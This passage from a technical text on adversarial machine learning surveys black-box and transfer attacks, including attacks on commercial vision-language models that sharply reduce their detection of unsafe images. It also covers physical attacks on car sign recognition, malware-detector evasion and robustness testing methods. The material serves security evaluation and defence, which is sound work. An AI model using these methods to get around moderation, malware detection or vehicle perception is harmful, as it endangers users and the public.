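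The attacker combines surrogates by averaging their losses. This preserves the part of the gradient that the models share, while the parts peculiar to each model tend to cancel. If those peculiar parts are independent and of equal size, averaging four models halves them. Randomly cropping, resizing or recolouring the image before each gradient calculation has a similar effect, because changes that work only at one exact position or brightness on the surrogate are not consistently reinforced.

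### Estimating the gradient from probabilities

Some interfaces return a probability for every label. The attacker can then calculate the loss for any input she sends, and measure how it responds to each pixel value. For value i she sends two images, one with the value raised by a small amount h and one with it lowered by h:

gᵢ ≈ [L(x + h·eᵢ) − L(x − h·eᵢ)] / 2h

Here eᵢ is a vector with 1 at position i and 0 everywhere else. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels holds 150,528 values, so estimating one gradient takes 301,056 queries, two per value. At ten queries a second, that takes more than eight hours, and a PGD run of 20 steps would need about 6 million queries.

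Changing all the values at once along random directions takes far fewer queries. The attacker uses two queries to measure the slope of the loss along each random direction u, multiplies u by that slope, and averages the results over all the directions. Suppose an input has two values and the true gradient is (0.4, −0.2). The slope is 0.2 along (1, 1) and 0.6 along (1, −1). The average of 0.2 × (1, 1) and 0.6 × (1, −1) is (0.4, −0.2), which equals the true gradient.

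With 150,528 values and 50 random directions, the estimate is very rough. The cosine of the angle between it and the true gradient is typically about √(50/150,528), or 0.018, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means no relation. But the estimate still points slightly uphill, and it needs 100 queries instead of 301,056, so the attacker can take many steps.

*Black-box Adversarial Attacks with Limited Queries and Information* (Ilyas, Engstrom and colleagues, 2018) used this method for targeted attacks on Inception v3, an ImageNet classifier, with an l∞ budget of 0.05 (about 13 colour steps). The attacks succeeded on 99.2% of images with a median of 11,550 queries. Inception v3 takes larger images, of 299 by 299 pixels, so estimating a single gradient by two-sided differences would have required 536,406 queries.

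*Square Attack* (Andriushchenko, Croce and colleagues, 2020) estimates no gradient at all. Under an l∞ budget it works by random search:

1. Cover the image with vertical stripes, moving each colour value by the full budget, up or down.
2. Pick a random square and set the change within it to plus or minus the full budget, separately for red, green and blue.
3. Query the model. Keep the new square if it brings the model closer to an error, and discard it otherwise.
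4. Repeat, with smaller squares as the search goes on.

On a 224 by 224 image, the first squares are about 50 pixels wide. Each proposal takes one query and keeps every value at the limit of its budget, where the most damaging changes lie under the linear approximation. With a budget of 0.05 and a limit of 10,000 queries, untargeted attacks failed on 0.3% of images for Inception v3 and on none for ResNet-50, another ImageNet classifier. Successful attacks took an average of 197 queries on Inception v3 and 73 on ResNet-50.

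Since Square Attack uses no gradient, gradient masking does not stop it.

### Attacks that use only the label

A label gives the attacker much less information, because nearly every small change to the input leaves the label the same. A small change alters the label only near the decision boundary, so label-only attacks begin by finding the boundary.

Boundary Attack, which Brendel, Rauber and Bethge published in 2018, starts from an image that the model already misclassifies, such as random noise. For a targeted attack, it starts from a real image of the target class. The algorithm then tries a random move that keeps the image at the same distance from the original, followed by a short step towards the original. It keeps the result if the label is still wrong. Over many moves, the image drifts along the model's decision boundary and comes to resemble the original. The method adjusts its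 step sizes according to how often the trial moves succeed.

HopSkipJump (Chen, Jordan and Wainwright, 2020) chooses its moves less blindly. Each round has three parts:

- **Finding the boundary.** A binary search on the line between the current wrong image and the original locates the point where the label changes. Ten queries narrow the position to about a thousandth of the line.
- **Estimating a direction.** The attacker adds many tiny random changes to that point. A change counts as +1 if the label is wrong and −1 if it is right. The average of the changes, weighted by these signs, points roughly straight away from the correct region.
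- **Jumping.** The image moves in that direction, far enough to leave room for the next search. If the label becomes correct again, the algorithm halves the jump.

The original version tries 100√t random changes in round t. Ten rounds take about 2,250 queries and thirty take about 11,200, plus the queries used for the searches and jumps. Chen, Jordan and Wainwright compared attacks after 1,000, 5,000 and 20,000 queries, and found that theirs produced much smaller changes than Boundary Attack with the same number of queries.

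Ilyas and colleagues also ran their random-direction method using only the model's labels. They replaced the missing probability with the share of slightly noisy copies of the image that received the target label.

| Attack | Output used | Goal and model | Success | Queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random directions | All probabilities | Targeted, Inception v3, l∞ budget 0.05 | 99.2% | 11,550 (median) |
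| Square Attack | All probabilities | Untargeted, Inception v3, l∞ budget 0.05 | 99.7% | 197 (mean) |
| Random directions | Top label | Targeted, Inception v3, l∞ budget 0.05 | 90% | 2.7 million (median) |
| Boundary Attack | Top label | Untargeted, ResNet-50, smallest l2 change | No fixed budget | About 1.2 million |

The attacks cannot be ranked from this table, because targeted attacks are harder and Boundary Attack ran until its change to the input stopped shrinking. The two random-direction rows are comparable, and they show that the median number of queries was more than 200 times as large when the attacker could not see the model's probabilities.

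### Transfer to commercial vision-language models

Commercial chat models that accept images (called vision-language models or multimodal large language models) usually answer in text, without giving probabilities for a fixed set of labels. Recent attacks on them rely mainly on transfer. These models use an image encoder to turn the image into vectors, which they pass to a language model. The companies keep their encoders secret, but attackers can download others, including several versions of CLIP.

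The attacker chooses a source image and a target image, for example a butterfly and a man asleep among cats. She changes the source so that the surrogate encoders represent it like the target. With M encoders E₁ to E_M, she maximises

(1/M) · Σ cos(Eₘ(x + δ), Eₘ(x_target)), subject to ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε

The commercial model then describes both the altered image and the target image. A judge model, GPT-4o in most of these studies, scores the similarity of the two descriptions from 0 to 1. The attack counts as successful if the score is above a chosen threshold.

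Li, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *A Frustratingly Simple Yet Highly Effective Attack Baseline*, introduced M-Attack, which set the standard for later work. At each step, the attack randomly crops the altered image, keeping between half and all of it, and compares the crop with the target. Without cropping, the altered image scored closer to the target on the surrogate models but fooled the commercial models least often, because the attack had overfitted to the surrogates.

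Four studies developed the approach further. Yuan, Mao and colleagues (2026), in *Frequency-Domain Regularized Adversarial Alignment for Transferable Attacks against Closed-Source MLLMs*, weaken the fine-grained part of the surrogate gradient, which they consider the most model-specific. Nie, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *One Attack to Fool Them All*, match the images at several late layers of the encoders instead of only the last, and switch off random parts of the encoders during the attack. Jia, Qin and colleagues (2026), in *Visual-Invariance-Augmented Feature Optimal Alignment for Transferable Adversarial Attacks against Closed-Source MLLMs*, vary brightness and colour balance and match individual regions of the images. Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy (2026), in *Where Can We Fool the Model's Mind?*, cover parts of the source image, record how another model's description changes, and concentrate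 the attack on the regions that matter most.

All five studies allowed perturbations of up to 16/255, twice the usual limit for small colour images, and ran attacks for up to 300 steps. The rates below are for attacks that did not query the target before the final test.

| Study | Surrogates | Image pairs | Threshold | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues | 3 | 100 | 0.3 | GPT-4o 95%, GPT-4.5 95%, Gemini 2.0 Flash 78%, Claude 3.7 Sonnet 37% |
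| Yuan and colleagues | 3 | 1,000 | 0.5 | GPT-5.4 44.5%, Gemini 3 Flash 50.8%, Claude Opus 4.6 76.8% |
| Nie and colleagues | 3 | 1,000 | 0.5 | GPT-5.4 77.2%, Gemini 3.1 80.9%, Claude 4.6 81.6% |
| Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy | 8 | 100 | 0.3 | GPT-5 93%, Gemini 3.5 Flash 81%, Claude Sonnet 4.6 64% |
| Jia and colleagues | 5 | 1,000 | 0.5 | GPT-5.6 (three versions) 56–61%, Gemini 3.7 Flash 81%, Claude Opus 5 76% |

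The success rate depends heavily on the threshold. Li and colleagues also labelled each target image with several keywords. GPT-4o's descriptions matched at least a quarter of the keywords for 82% of the images, but all of them for only 13%. The attacks usually convey the target's main subject but often lose the details. The judge seems reasonably reliable, since human raters agreed with it on 93.7% of the 300 cases that Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy had them check.

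Rates from different studies are harder to compare. Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy measured a 9% success rate for M-Attack on Claude Sonnet 4.6, while Yuan et al. and Jia et al. each measured about 42%. Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy used a looser threshold, which should have produced a higher rate. The samples and prompts differed, but the gap is large enough to cast doubt on the size of the improvement that Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy report on that model.

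Comparisons are more reliable within a single study. Nie and colleagues averaged a 60.0% success rate on six commercial models with one surrogate, at most 74.9% with two, 81.4% with three and 82.2% with four. The attack by Yuan and colleagues depended much more on having several surrogates. With only one, its success rate fell to 6% on GPT-5.4 and 23% on Claude. The average for Nie and colleagues also rose with the perturbation budget, from 47.7% at 8/255 to 67.3% at 12/255.

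The same examples also worked on tasks other than description. When Nie and colleagues tested image moderation, the attack reduced the share of unsafe images recognised from 76.3% to 9.1% for GPT-5.5 and from 65.7% to 1.0% for Claude Opus 4.8. Letting the model reason for longer did not reliably weaken the attack. On GPT-5.5, high reasoning effort raised the attack's success rate from 64% to 70%, perhaps because the model was reasoning from an image it had already misread.

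Newer versions have not been consistently safer. Jia and colleagues used the same image pairs throughout, and their success rate fell from 70% on GPT-5.5 to between 56% and 61% on the GPT-5.6 versions, but rose from 78% on Gemini 3.5 Flash to 81% on Gemini 3.7 Flash. *On Success and Simplicity* (2026) found the small GPT-5 models more robust than the small GPT-4.1 models, but the attack in *Adversarial Attacks Against MLLMs via Progressive Resolution Processing and Adaptive Feature Alignment* (2026) succeeded on 69.2% of images with Claude 4.6 and 76.5% with Claude 4.7. In November 2026, *Beyond Random Starts* (Shahgir, Khan and colleagues) raised the success rate of an already strong attack on GPT-6.1 Sol, Claude Opus 5.5 and Gemini 4 Argon by 4.4 percentage points.

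These attacks take little computation. Nie and colleagues needed about 245 seconds per image on one consumer graphics card, or 86 seconds for a version that still averaged 71.7%. Shahgir and colleagues reduced the computation further by training a generator on 50,400 image pairs. It produces a starting change in a few passes, and refining that change with 50 gradient steps achieved 63.4% success, compared with 61.6% for 300 steps from a random start. *Universal Adversarial Attacks against Closed-Source MLLMs via Target-View Routed Meta Optimization* (2026) computes one change that steers many different images towards the same target, so the attacker can reuse it.

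Querying the target model can make a transfer attack more successful. Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy also tested the partly covered images on the target, using 121 queries per image. The success rate rose from 93% to 97% on GPT-5 and from 64% to 70% on Claude Sonnet 4.6.

### How much protection hidden parameters give

Keeping a model's parameters secret and returning less output both make some attacks more expensive. At an assumed price of $1 per 1,000 queries, the median targeted attack by Ilyas and colleagues would cost about $12 if the model returned full probabilities and $2,700 if it returned only labels. A company can raise the cost further by limiting queries or watching for long runs of nearly identical images.

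None of this does much against pure transfer, in which the target may receive only the finished image. Secrecy protects a model against such attacks only to the extent that its gradients differ from those of public models, and the company cannot easily measure that difference. On GPT-5.4, Nie and colleagues measured a success rate of 29.1% for M-Attack and 77.2% for their own attack, with the same surrogates, budget and threshold. Testing with M-Attack alone would therefore have made the model seem far safer than it was.

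An attacker may also need only one success. If each image works 60% of the time and failures are independent, at least one of three will work 94% of the time. Failures probably cluster on difficult targets, which would lower that figure. Secrecy helps more when the attacker needs an exact output or has to keep the change to the image very small.

A failed black-box attack is therefore a poor reason for a company to skip white-box testing of its own model. The company has the parameters, so it can measure the weakness directly instead of estimating how closely outsiders' surrogates match the model.

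## Attacks on road signs, malware detectors and tabular data

The attacks described so far assume that the attacker can set every pixel value directly. An attacker who wants to fool a car's camera, an antivirus program or a lender's credit model usually has less control. She can alter a road sign, a program file or a loan application, but the target system computes the model's input from it.

### Objects that have to fool a camera

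Photographs of a road sign vary in distance, angle and light, and a printer may get the colours of a sticker slightly wrong. Adversarial images made by the usual methods often stop working after such small changes.

Athalye, Engstrom and colleagues (2017), in *Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples*, dealt with this by building the variation into the attack. Their method, expectation over transformation (EOT), maximises

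E[ log P(t | T(x′)) − λ · d(T(x′), T(x)) ]

Here t is the target label, T is a random transformation such as a rotation or a change of lighting, and E is the average over the transformations the attacker expects. The distance d measures how different the altered and original objects look after the same transformation, and λ sets the weight given to that difference.

Suppose a sign has only two views, near and far. One pattern gives the target label a probability of 0.99 in the near view and 0.01 in the far view, so the average logarithm is −2.31. Another gives 0.6 in both views, for an average of −0.51. The second pattern scores higher under EOT because a view in which the attack fails has a probability near zero, and the logarithm of that probability is a large negative number. When there are thousands of possible views, the attacker averages over a new random sample of them at each gradient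 step.

For 3D objects, the attacker changes the surface colours and treats rendering as part of the transformation. In any fixed pose, each rendered pixel is a weighted sum of surface colours plus a constant, so the gradient is easy to compute.

Athalye and colleagues 3D-printed a turtle and a baseball with adversarial colourings and photographed each 100 times from different viewpoints. An ImageNet classifier labelled the turtle a rifle in 82 photographs and a turtle in only 2. It labelled the baseball an espresso in 59 and recognised it in 10. In simulation, the attack produced the target label in 83.4% of views of solid objects and 96.4% of views of flat images. Making the attack work across a wider range of transformations generally required a more visible change to the object.

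### Patches, light and shadows

An attacker who doesn't need to hide the change can use an adversarial patch, a printed pattern that she places somewhere in the scene. Brown, Mané and colleagues (2017), in *Adversarial Patch*, optimised one by averaging over photographs and positions as well as rotations and sizes:

maximise E[ log P(t | A(p, x, l, T)) ]

The function A pastes the patch p, transformed by T, into the photograph x at position l. Anyone can print the patch, and it works in scenes the attacker has never seen because the average covers many photographs. A classifier labelled a photograph of a banana on a table "banana" with 97% confidence. With a "toaster" sticker beside the banana, the label became "toaster" with 99% confidence. A picture of a real toaster of the same size was much less effective. Brown and colleagues suggest that the classifier has to pick one label for a scene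 with several objects, so it learns to label the most conspicuous object.

The sticker attack was white-box. Against a phone app whose model the attackers did not know, the patch worked only when it filled a large part of the picture.

An attacker does not always need to touch the object. *Robust Vision Systems for Connected and Autonomous Vehicles* (Gupta and Passerone, 2026) reviews attacks on vehicles' cameras and laser scanners (LiDAR). In one, researchers used a round mirror to reflect sunlight onto a 30 km/h sign, which a classifier then identified as 80 km/h. Another uses flickering LEDs. People see steady light, but many cameras record an image row by row, so the flicker appears as stripes across the sign. Reflective patches can stay inconspicuous by day and take effect in a car's headlights at night. Other researchers put posters on the road that made detectors report nonexistent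 obstacles, or 3D-printed shapes that LiDAR software mistook for vehicles.

### Road signs and commercial cars

Most of these experiments used academic models. In *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*, presented at the NDSS security conference in 2025, Wang, Xie and colleagues (2024) tested whether such attacks work on cars that people can buy. They borrowed or rented four car models from best-selling US brands, all from 2023 or 2024. They reproduced three published attacks, RP₂, SIB and FTE, which put stickers on a sign to stop a detector from finding it.

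Wang and colleagues computed the attacks on two public surrogate models and tested them on stop signs and 25 mph signs. Not every car recognised both signs, which left 30 combinations to test. They drove each one three times at 5 mph on an empty rooftop car park. The attack succeeded on all three drives in two combinations and on none in the other 28, an overall success rate of 6.67%. The original papers reported an average success rate of 51.6% when transferring the attacks between academic models.

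Both successful attacks used stop signs and fooled the same car. One used RP₂, which had the lowest transfer rate in the original papers, 18.9%. FTE had the highest, 89.8%, but never worked. The published rates were therefore a poor guide to which attack would fool a particular car.

Wang and colleagues found a possible reason, which is that some of the cars keep a detected sign in memory until they pass its location. The researchers showed a sign to a stationary car for one to three seconds, hid it for up to a minute, and then drove the car past the spot where the sign had been. Three of the four cars still responded as if the sign were there.

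A hiding attack must therefore work during the whole approach, while an attack that makes a false sign appear needs to work only once. Divide the approach into m stretches, each just long enough for the car to store a sign, and let fⱼ be the attack's success rate in stretch j. Then

- hiding succeeds with probability f₁ × f₂ × … × fₘ
- appearing succeeds with probability 1 − (1 − f₁)(1 − f₂)…(1 − fₘ)

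If the success rate is 50% in each of five stretches, a hiding attack works 3.1% of the time and an appearing attack works 96.9% of the time. Wang and colleagues applied the formula to white-box attacks on academic models, using printed stop signs outdoors.

| Hiding attack | Success averaged over video frames | Success against a car with sign memory (calculated) |
|---|---|---|
| RP₂ | 56.8% | 6.6% |
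| SIB | 87.1% | 45.1% |
| FTE | 47.5% | 5.2% |

The calculated rate for SIB's appearing attack was 87.6%, but Wang and colleagues did not test appearing attacks on the commercial cars. We can therefore infer little about false signs from the low overall success rate.

Memory can't fully explain the failed attacks either, because the one car without it resisted all six attacks it faced, and the car that was fooled twice had it. The formula also assumes that success in one stretch is independent of success in the next, which is doubtful when the same sticker is in view throughout. The test speed may also have favoured the cars. An approach of 50 metres takes about 22 seconds at 5 mph but less than 4 at 30 mph, so a car at the higher speed has far fewer chances to detect the sign.

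### Stripes and depth

Some vehicles and robots estimate distance with two cameras side by side. The software finds each point of the left image in the right image and measures how far it has shifted. Nearer objects shift more. For two cameras 0.2 metres apart with a focal length of 1,000 pixels, the distance in metres is 200 divided by the shift in pixels, so a shift of 20 pixels means 10 metres.

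Stripes make the match ambiguous. *DepthVanish* (2025) expresses this as

C(x, d) ≈ C(x, d + ns)

where C is the mismatch when the software assumes a shift of d at point x, s is the spacing of the stripes and n is any whole number. If the stripes repeat every 5 pixels, shifts of 15 and 25 pixels fit about as well as the true 20. The software may then place the object at 13.3 or 8 metres instead of 10.

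The University of Florida's *Simple visual patterns can trick AI-powered vehicles and robots, UF research finds* (September 2026) reports that Sara Rampazzi's team found this weakness in several sensors, conventional algorithms and AI models. When the team projected a checkerboard-like pattern onto the back of a vehicle, the perception system judged part of the vehicle to be closer than it was, enough to trigger a response such as braking. A fence with regular slats can cause the same error without any attacker.

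The pattern does not have to cover the whole scene, but its design matters. In *DepthVanish*, a small patch with a simply repeated pattern had almost no effect. The model estimated the distance to an object 7 metres away as 7.1 metres.

### Malware has to keep working

A malware detector converts a file into numbers, called features, such as its size or how often each byte value occurs. An attacker can use gradient methods to find features that the detector would accept, but a working program with those features may not exist. *Intriguing Properties of Adversarial ML Attacks in the Problem Space* (Pierazzi, Pendlebury and colleagues, 2019) calls this the inverse feature-mapping problem. The paper distinguishes feature-space attacks, which change only the numbers, from problem-space attacks, which change the real object.

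Suppose 10% of the bytes in a 400 KB program are zeros, and the gradient points towards a higher share at the same file size. Adding 100 KB of zeros raises the share to 28% but also makes the file a quarter larger. Pierazzi and colleagues call such unintended changes side-effect features. They may help or hurt the attack, so the attacker has to measure the detector's response to the whole altered file.

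An attack in problem space has to satisfy four kinds of constraint:

- **Available transformations.** The attacker can make only certain changes, for example adding content but not removing it.
- **Preserved semantics.** The program must still do its job. No general procedure can prove that two programs behave identically, so researchers rely on tests.
- **Plausibility.** The result should look normal to a person who inspects it.
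- **Robustness to preprocessing.** The change must survive ordinary clean-up. One early attack on Android malware detectors added unused permissions, which a defender could simply detect and remove.

Studies differ in how strictly they check the second constraint. *Learning to Look Benign* (2026) points out that an altered file may have a valid format but fail to run, or may run without doing anything malicious. Only a file that keeps its full function is a realistic threat.

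### Searching for changes that preserve function

Demetrio, Biggio and colleagues (2020), in *Functionality-preserving Black-box Optimization of Adversarial Windows Malware*, avoided repeated testing by allowing only changes that should leave a program's behaviour intact. Their attack, GAMMA, copies data from harmless programs into parts of the malicious file that never execute. It minimises

f(x ⊕ s) + λ · C(s)

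where x ⊕ s is the file x with the added content s, f is the detector's malware score, C is the amount of added data and λ is the penalty on size. A genetic algorithm does the search. It starts with ten random mixtures of harmless content, keeps the best, combines and slightly alters them, and queries the detector again.

Demetrio and colleagues attacked two detectors with 500 malware samples. MalConv is a neural network that reads a file's raw bytes, and GBDT is a set of decision trees that uses 2,381 features. Without an attack, MalConv detected 69% of a larger malware collection and GBDT detected 95%. The table gives the results after about 500 queries per file, when GAMMA added the content to the file as new sections.

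| Size penalty λ | Still detected by GBDT | Average data added | Still detected by MalConv | Average data added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10⁻³ | 57% | 356 KB | 39% | 359 KB |
| 10⁻⁶ | 22% | 643 KB | 10% | 487 KB |
| 10⁻⁹ | 14% | 1,227 KB | 4% | 935 KB |

Hiding the score and returning only a label barely helped the detectors. GBDT still detected just 21% of the files and MalConv 4%. With images, hiding the probabilities made one attack need over 200 times as many queries. With malware, most files evade detection once enough harmless content is added, and the attack can then focus on adding less.

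Commercial antivirus products did better. Demetrio and colleagues submitted 200 files optimised against GBDT to VirusTotal, a service that runs about 70 antivirus programs. The average number of programs that detected a file fell from 46.6 to 34.5, compared with 40.8 when they added random data instead. One product's detection rate fell from 93.5% to 30.5%, while another's fell only from 83.5% to 73%. *Adversarial Malware Generation in Linux ELF Binaries via Semantic-Preserving Transformations* (2026) cites a larger gap for a different attack, which evaded a GBDT detector 53.84% of the time but leading antivirus engines only 2.31% of the time on average.

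Part of the reason may be that commercial products combine several detectors. Ponte, Demetrio and colleagues (2026), in *Windows Malware Detector as a Compound AI System*, built an open three-layer system to study this. The system compares a file with known malware signatures, then applies a GBDT model, and finally runs the remaining files in an emulator and classifies their behaviour. They attacked it with 700 malware samples, using GAMMA and a simpler method that appends bytes to the file.

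The signatures alone stopped about 75% of the attacks, even when the attacker had a copy of the GBDT model. Some of the harmless content that GAMMA added triggered a signature. Once the attacker knew the signatures and avoided them, the signatures stopped only about 25% of the attacks.

The most robust version was slow, taking at least four seconds per file on average, because it ran every apparently harmless program in the emulator. Other versions were about ten times faster because they skipped this step when the GBDT model was confident, but an attacker who fooled that model could bypass the last layer. Ponte and colleagues expect their robustness figures to be optimistic because they did not attack the behavioural layer directly.

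Newer attacks also change parts of a file that the program uses. *PhantomCall* (2026) alters the pattern of calls between a program's functions and evaded three research detectors in 85% to 100% of cases. In sandbox tests, 86% to 97% of the evasive files checked kept their original behaviour.

### Why small changes to a table can be impossible

Tabular data consist of records with named fields, such as loan applications. Suppose an applicant asks for $12,000 over 36 months at 12% annual interest, which gives a monthly payment of $398.57. An attack designed for images might change every number slightly:

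| Field | Original | After the attack | Problem |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loan amount | $12,000 | $11,900 | None by itself |
| Term in months | 36 | 35.4 | The lender offers only 36 or 60 |
| Monthly payment | $398.57 | $402.10 | Even over 36 months, $11,900 would cost $395.25 |
| Rents / owns / has a mortgage | 1 / 0 / 0 | 0.97 / 0.03 / 0.03 | The applicant must be in exactly one category |
| Past defaults | 1 | 0.9 | A count must be whole, and the applicant can't change her history |

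*FraudBench* (2026) treats records that break such rules as invalid rather than as adversarial examples. Rounding each field separately would repair the categories but not the payment, which depends on three other values. The lender's software may also calculate features that the attacker never sees. *TabularBench* (2024) explains that relations between fields may have no usable gradient, so ordinary gradient attacks often fail to produce valid records.

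Even a valid record may not represent a realistic fraud. *Adversarial Training for Tabular Credit Scoring* (2026) acknowledges that its attacks do not fully reflect what borrowers can feasibly change, what they stand to gain, or how lenders verify applications. For example, an applicant can ask for a smaller loan, but a lender may detect a false income by requesting payslips.

Silva, Maia and colleagues (2026) measured how much such constraints matter in *Realistic Robustness Evaluation of Tabular Data Driven Models*. They tested a decision-tree model that classifies network traffic as normal or as one of several attacks. It uses four features: the number of bytes sent, the longest gap between packets, the protocol and the state of the connection. The model was 99.3% accurate on 1,000 unaltered records.

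HopSkipJump, the label-only attack, changed the model's prediction for 81.8% of the records. Most of the altered records were invalid, and some had values as high as 247,739 in columns that can hold only 0 or 1. Silva and colleagues' tool, AURORA, gives less weight to invalid or distant records, which reduced the 81.8% figure to 0.12%. When they instead rounded HopSkipJump's results to valid values, the attack changed 42.9% of the predictions.

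A2PM, an attack that followed the rules for tabular data from the start, still changed 89.2% of the model's predictions. It processed all the records in 0.17 seconds, while HopSkipJump took more than three minutes.

AURORA also combines its measurements into a robustness score from 0 to 100. With the original image-style attacks, the model scored 83 on average and 73 in the worst case. With the attacks suited to tables, it scored 65 and 13. An analyst who used only the image-style attacks would have judged a very weak model to be robust, even after correctly discounting the invalid results.

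The 89.2% figure applies only to records, because Silva and colleagues did not generate real traffic to show that an intruder could produce the altered records and still carry out the attack. AURORA checks that each category is valid, but they leave dependencies between features to future work.

### What a norm leaves out

In the loan example, changing the housing entry from 1 / 0 / 0 to 0.97 / 0.03 / 0.03 has an l∞ size of only 0.03, but no applicant can make that change. Changing it to 0 / 1 / 0 has an l∞ size of 1, the largest possible, but an applicant can do it by ticking one false box on a form. For this field, the harder change has the smaller norm.

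Norms also do not measure the effort behind a physical attack. With almost no effort, an attacker can use a sticker or a reflection to change thousands of pixel values by far more than 8/255. High accuracy within that limit is therefore no evidence that a classifier will resist a patch, as Brown and colleagues warned in 2017. For malware, Pierazzi and colleagues likewise argue that a limit on changes in feature space matters less than whether the altered program meets the four constraints.

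Limiting the size of the change is often still useful. EOT penalises visible differences, GAMMA penalises added data, and a bank employee may reject an application that looks odd. *Constrained Adaptive Attack* (2024) kept the l2 norm for loan and similar records even after adding rules about how fields relate, because nobody had compared the proposed alternatives to the norm with human judgement.

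A tester of these systems has to describe in practical terms what the attacker can do. For a road sign, the description includes the size of the sticker and the distances, speeds and lighting conditions under which it must work. For malware, it includes the permitted changes and a test that the program still functions. For a loan application, it includes the fields that the applicant can alter without being caught.

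## Measuring robustness before release

A single adversarial example proves that a model can fail. Before release, the designer also needs to know how often it fails under stated, reproducible conditions.

### The steps of an assessment

For a classifier, the analyst usually works in this order:

1. **Fix the threat model.** State the attacker's goal, knowledge and limits in advance, for example an untargeted white-box attack with an l∞ budget of 8/255. An analyst who picks the budget afterwards can pick one that flatters the model.
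2. **Choose the test data.** Use inputs that played no part in training the model or tuning its defence.
3. **Record clean accuracy.** Some inputs will be wrong without any attack.
4. **Run several attacks** on the inputs that the model classifies correctly.
5. **Count an input as failed if any attack succeeds.**
6. **Report robust accuracy**, together with the norm, the budget, the attacks and the number of inputs.

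The fifth step matters because an attacker needs only one method that works. Suppose a model classifies 90 of 100 images correctly, and two attacks each fool it on 30 of those 90, with 20 images in common. Either attack alone gives a robust accuracy of 60%. Together they fool the model on 40 images, so its robust accuracy against both is 50%.

The test data should resemble what the system will face. In a test of spam filters, Biggio and colleagues sorted a collection of e-mails by order of arrival, then trained on the first 10,000 and tested on the next 10,000, because a working filter always receives newer mail than it learned from. They altered only the spam, since senders of legitimate mail have no reason to evade a filter.

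For an identity check, the share of impostors accepted can be a more useful measure than accuracy. Biggio and colleagues also tested a system that combines a face match with a fingerprint match. At a setting that accepted 90% of genuine users, it accepted 0.1% of impostors. With a perfect copy of the user's face, an impostor got in 10% of the time, and with a perfect copy of the fingerprint, about 70%. These results contradict the common belief that an attacker must fake both. Fakes are rarely perfect in practice, so these rates may overstate the risk.

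### Robust accuracy and attack success rate

Researchers report the result of an attack in two ways:

robust accuracy = inputs still correct under attack / all test inputs

attack success rate = correct inputs that the attack turns into errors / inputs correct before the attack

If a is the clean accuracy and r the robust accuracy, the attack success rate is (a − r)/a. *Auditing Adversarial Robustness with Training-time Canaries* (Jung and Szyller, 2026) reports a clean accuracy of 84.22% and a robust accuracy of 49.43% for a CIFAR-10 network trained on adversarial examples. Out of 10,000 test images, the network classified 8,422 correctly before the attack and 4,943 afterwards, so the attack caused 3,479 new errors. The success rate is 3,479/8,422, or 41.3%. The 1,578 images that the network misclassified before the attack lower its robust accuracy but don't affect the success rate.

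Robust accuracy and attack success rate can therefore rank models differently. A model with 90% clean and 54% robust accuracy has an attack success rate of 40%. A model with 70% clean and 49% robust accuracy looks better by attack success rate, at 30%, but classifies fewer attacked images correctly.

### Sampling error

A test set is only a sample of the inputs the model will meet. For a robust accuracy r measured on n inputs, the 95% interval is approximately

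r ± 1.96 · √(r(1 − r)/n)

With r = 0.75 and n = 1,000, the square root is 0.0137 and the interval is ±2.7 percentage points, from 72.3% to 77.7%. With 10,000 images, the interval shrinks to ±0.8 points. Strong attacks are slow, so evaluators often use only about 1,000 images. *Reducing information dependency does not cause training data privacy* (2026), for example, used 1,024 for each model and ran the attacks at several budgets.

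Testing two models on the same images makes the comparison more precise. Suppose one model withstands the attack on 750 of 1,000 images and the other on 770. If they were tested on separate samples, the 2-point difference would have an interval of ±3.7 points and could easily be due to chance. If they were tested on the same images and their results differ on only 60, the interval is ±1.5 points, and the second model is probably better.

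Robust accuracy also varies between training runs. Habibi, Ziu and colleagues (2026), in *Neither Adversarial Training Nor Purification*, trained one design five times and found an average robust accuracy of 76.63%, with a standard deviation of 0.76 percentage points.

### Why attacks give only an upper bound

A model is robust on an input only if no allowed change fools it. A successful attack proves that the model is not robust on that input, but an attack tries only some of the allowed changes and can miss one that would work. Measured robust accuracy can therefore be too high, but never too low, for the images tested, and the sampling interval does not account for this error.

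Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2020), in *RobustBench*, note that computing exact robust accuracy is NP-hard even for single-layer networks, so no known method does it efficiently in general. Mathematical proofs give a lower bound, though often a very loose one. For one unusually favourable MNIST model, Croce and Hein report that attacks left 93.96% accuracy while a proof guaranteed 93.32%, so the true figure lies between the two.

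### Security evaluation curves

A security evaluation curve plots a model's performance against attack strength. Robust accuracy at a single budget does not show how the model would perform under slightly stronger attacks. For a norm-limited attack, the curve's height at budget ε is the share of test inputs whose smallest successful change is larger than ε.

Two such curves can cross. Suppose the smallest successful changes to five images are 3, 9, 9, 10 and 10 colour steps for model A, and 1, 2, 12, 15 and 20 for model B. At a budget of 8, A withstands the attack on four images and B on three. At a budget of 11, A fails on all five, while B still withstands the attack on three. A does better against weak attacks because only one of its images is very fragile, but its other four all fail at 9 or 10 steps.

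In *Adversarial Frontiers*, Scionis, Melis and colleagues (2026) found cases where the ranking of two models changed with the perturbation budget. At the usual l2 budget of 0.5, one CIFAR-10 model kept 70.3% accuracy and another, trained against three norms together, kept 58.9%. At larger budgets, the second model was more accurate.

Attack strength can be measured by something other than a norm, such as the number of words a spammer changes. Biggio and colleagues compared eight spam filters, built from two kinds of linear classifier with vocabularies of 1,000 to 20,000 words. The simulated spammer knew every weight and could add or disguise a limited number of words, starting with those with the largest weights. The researchers measured how much spam each filter caught while blocking at most 10% of legitimate mail.

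Without an attack, the eight filters performed about equally well. Their performance diverged as the attacker changed more words, and after 30 to 50 changes, depending on the filter, all the spam got through. One filter with 20,000 words performed best at every attack strength, but testing without an attack would have given the designer no reason to choose it.

The same plot works for poisoning, with the share of poisoned training data as the attack strength. Biggio and colleagues compared two settings of a network intrusion detector. The setting that fit individual training examples more closely performed slightly better on clean data, but fell behind when only about 1% of the training data was poisoned. The other setting's performance barely changed until the share passed 30%.

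### What each part of AutoAttack catches

AutoAttack runs four attacks in a fixed order, and each one receives only the images on which the earlier attacks failed:

1. **Auto-PGD with cross-entropy**, in one run of 100 steps.
2. **Auto-PGD with the targeted DLR loss**, in nine runs, each aimed at a different likely wrong label.
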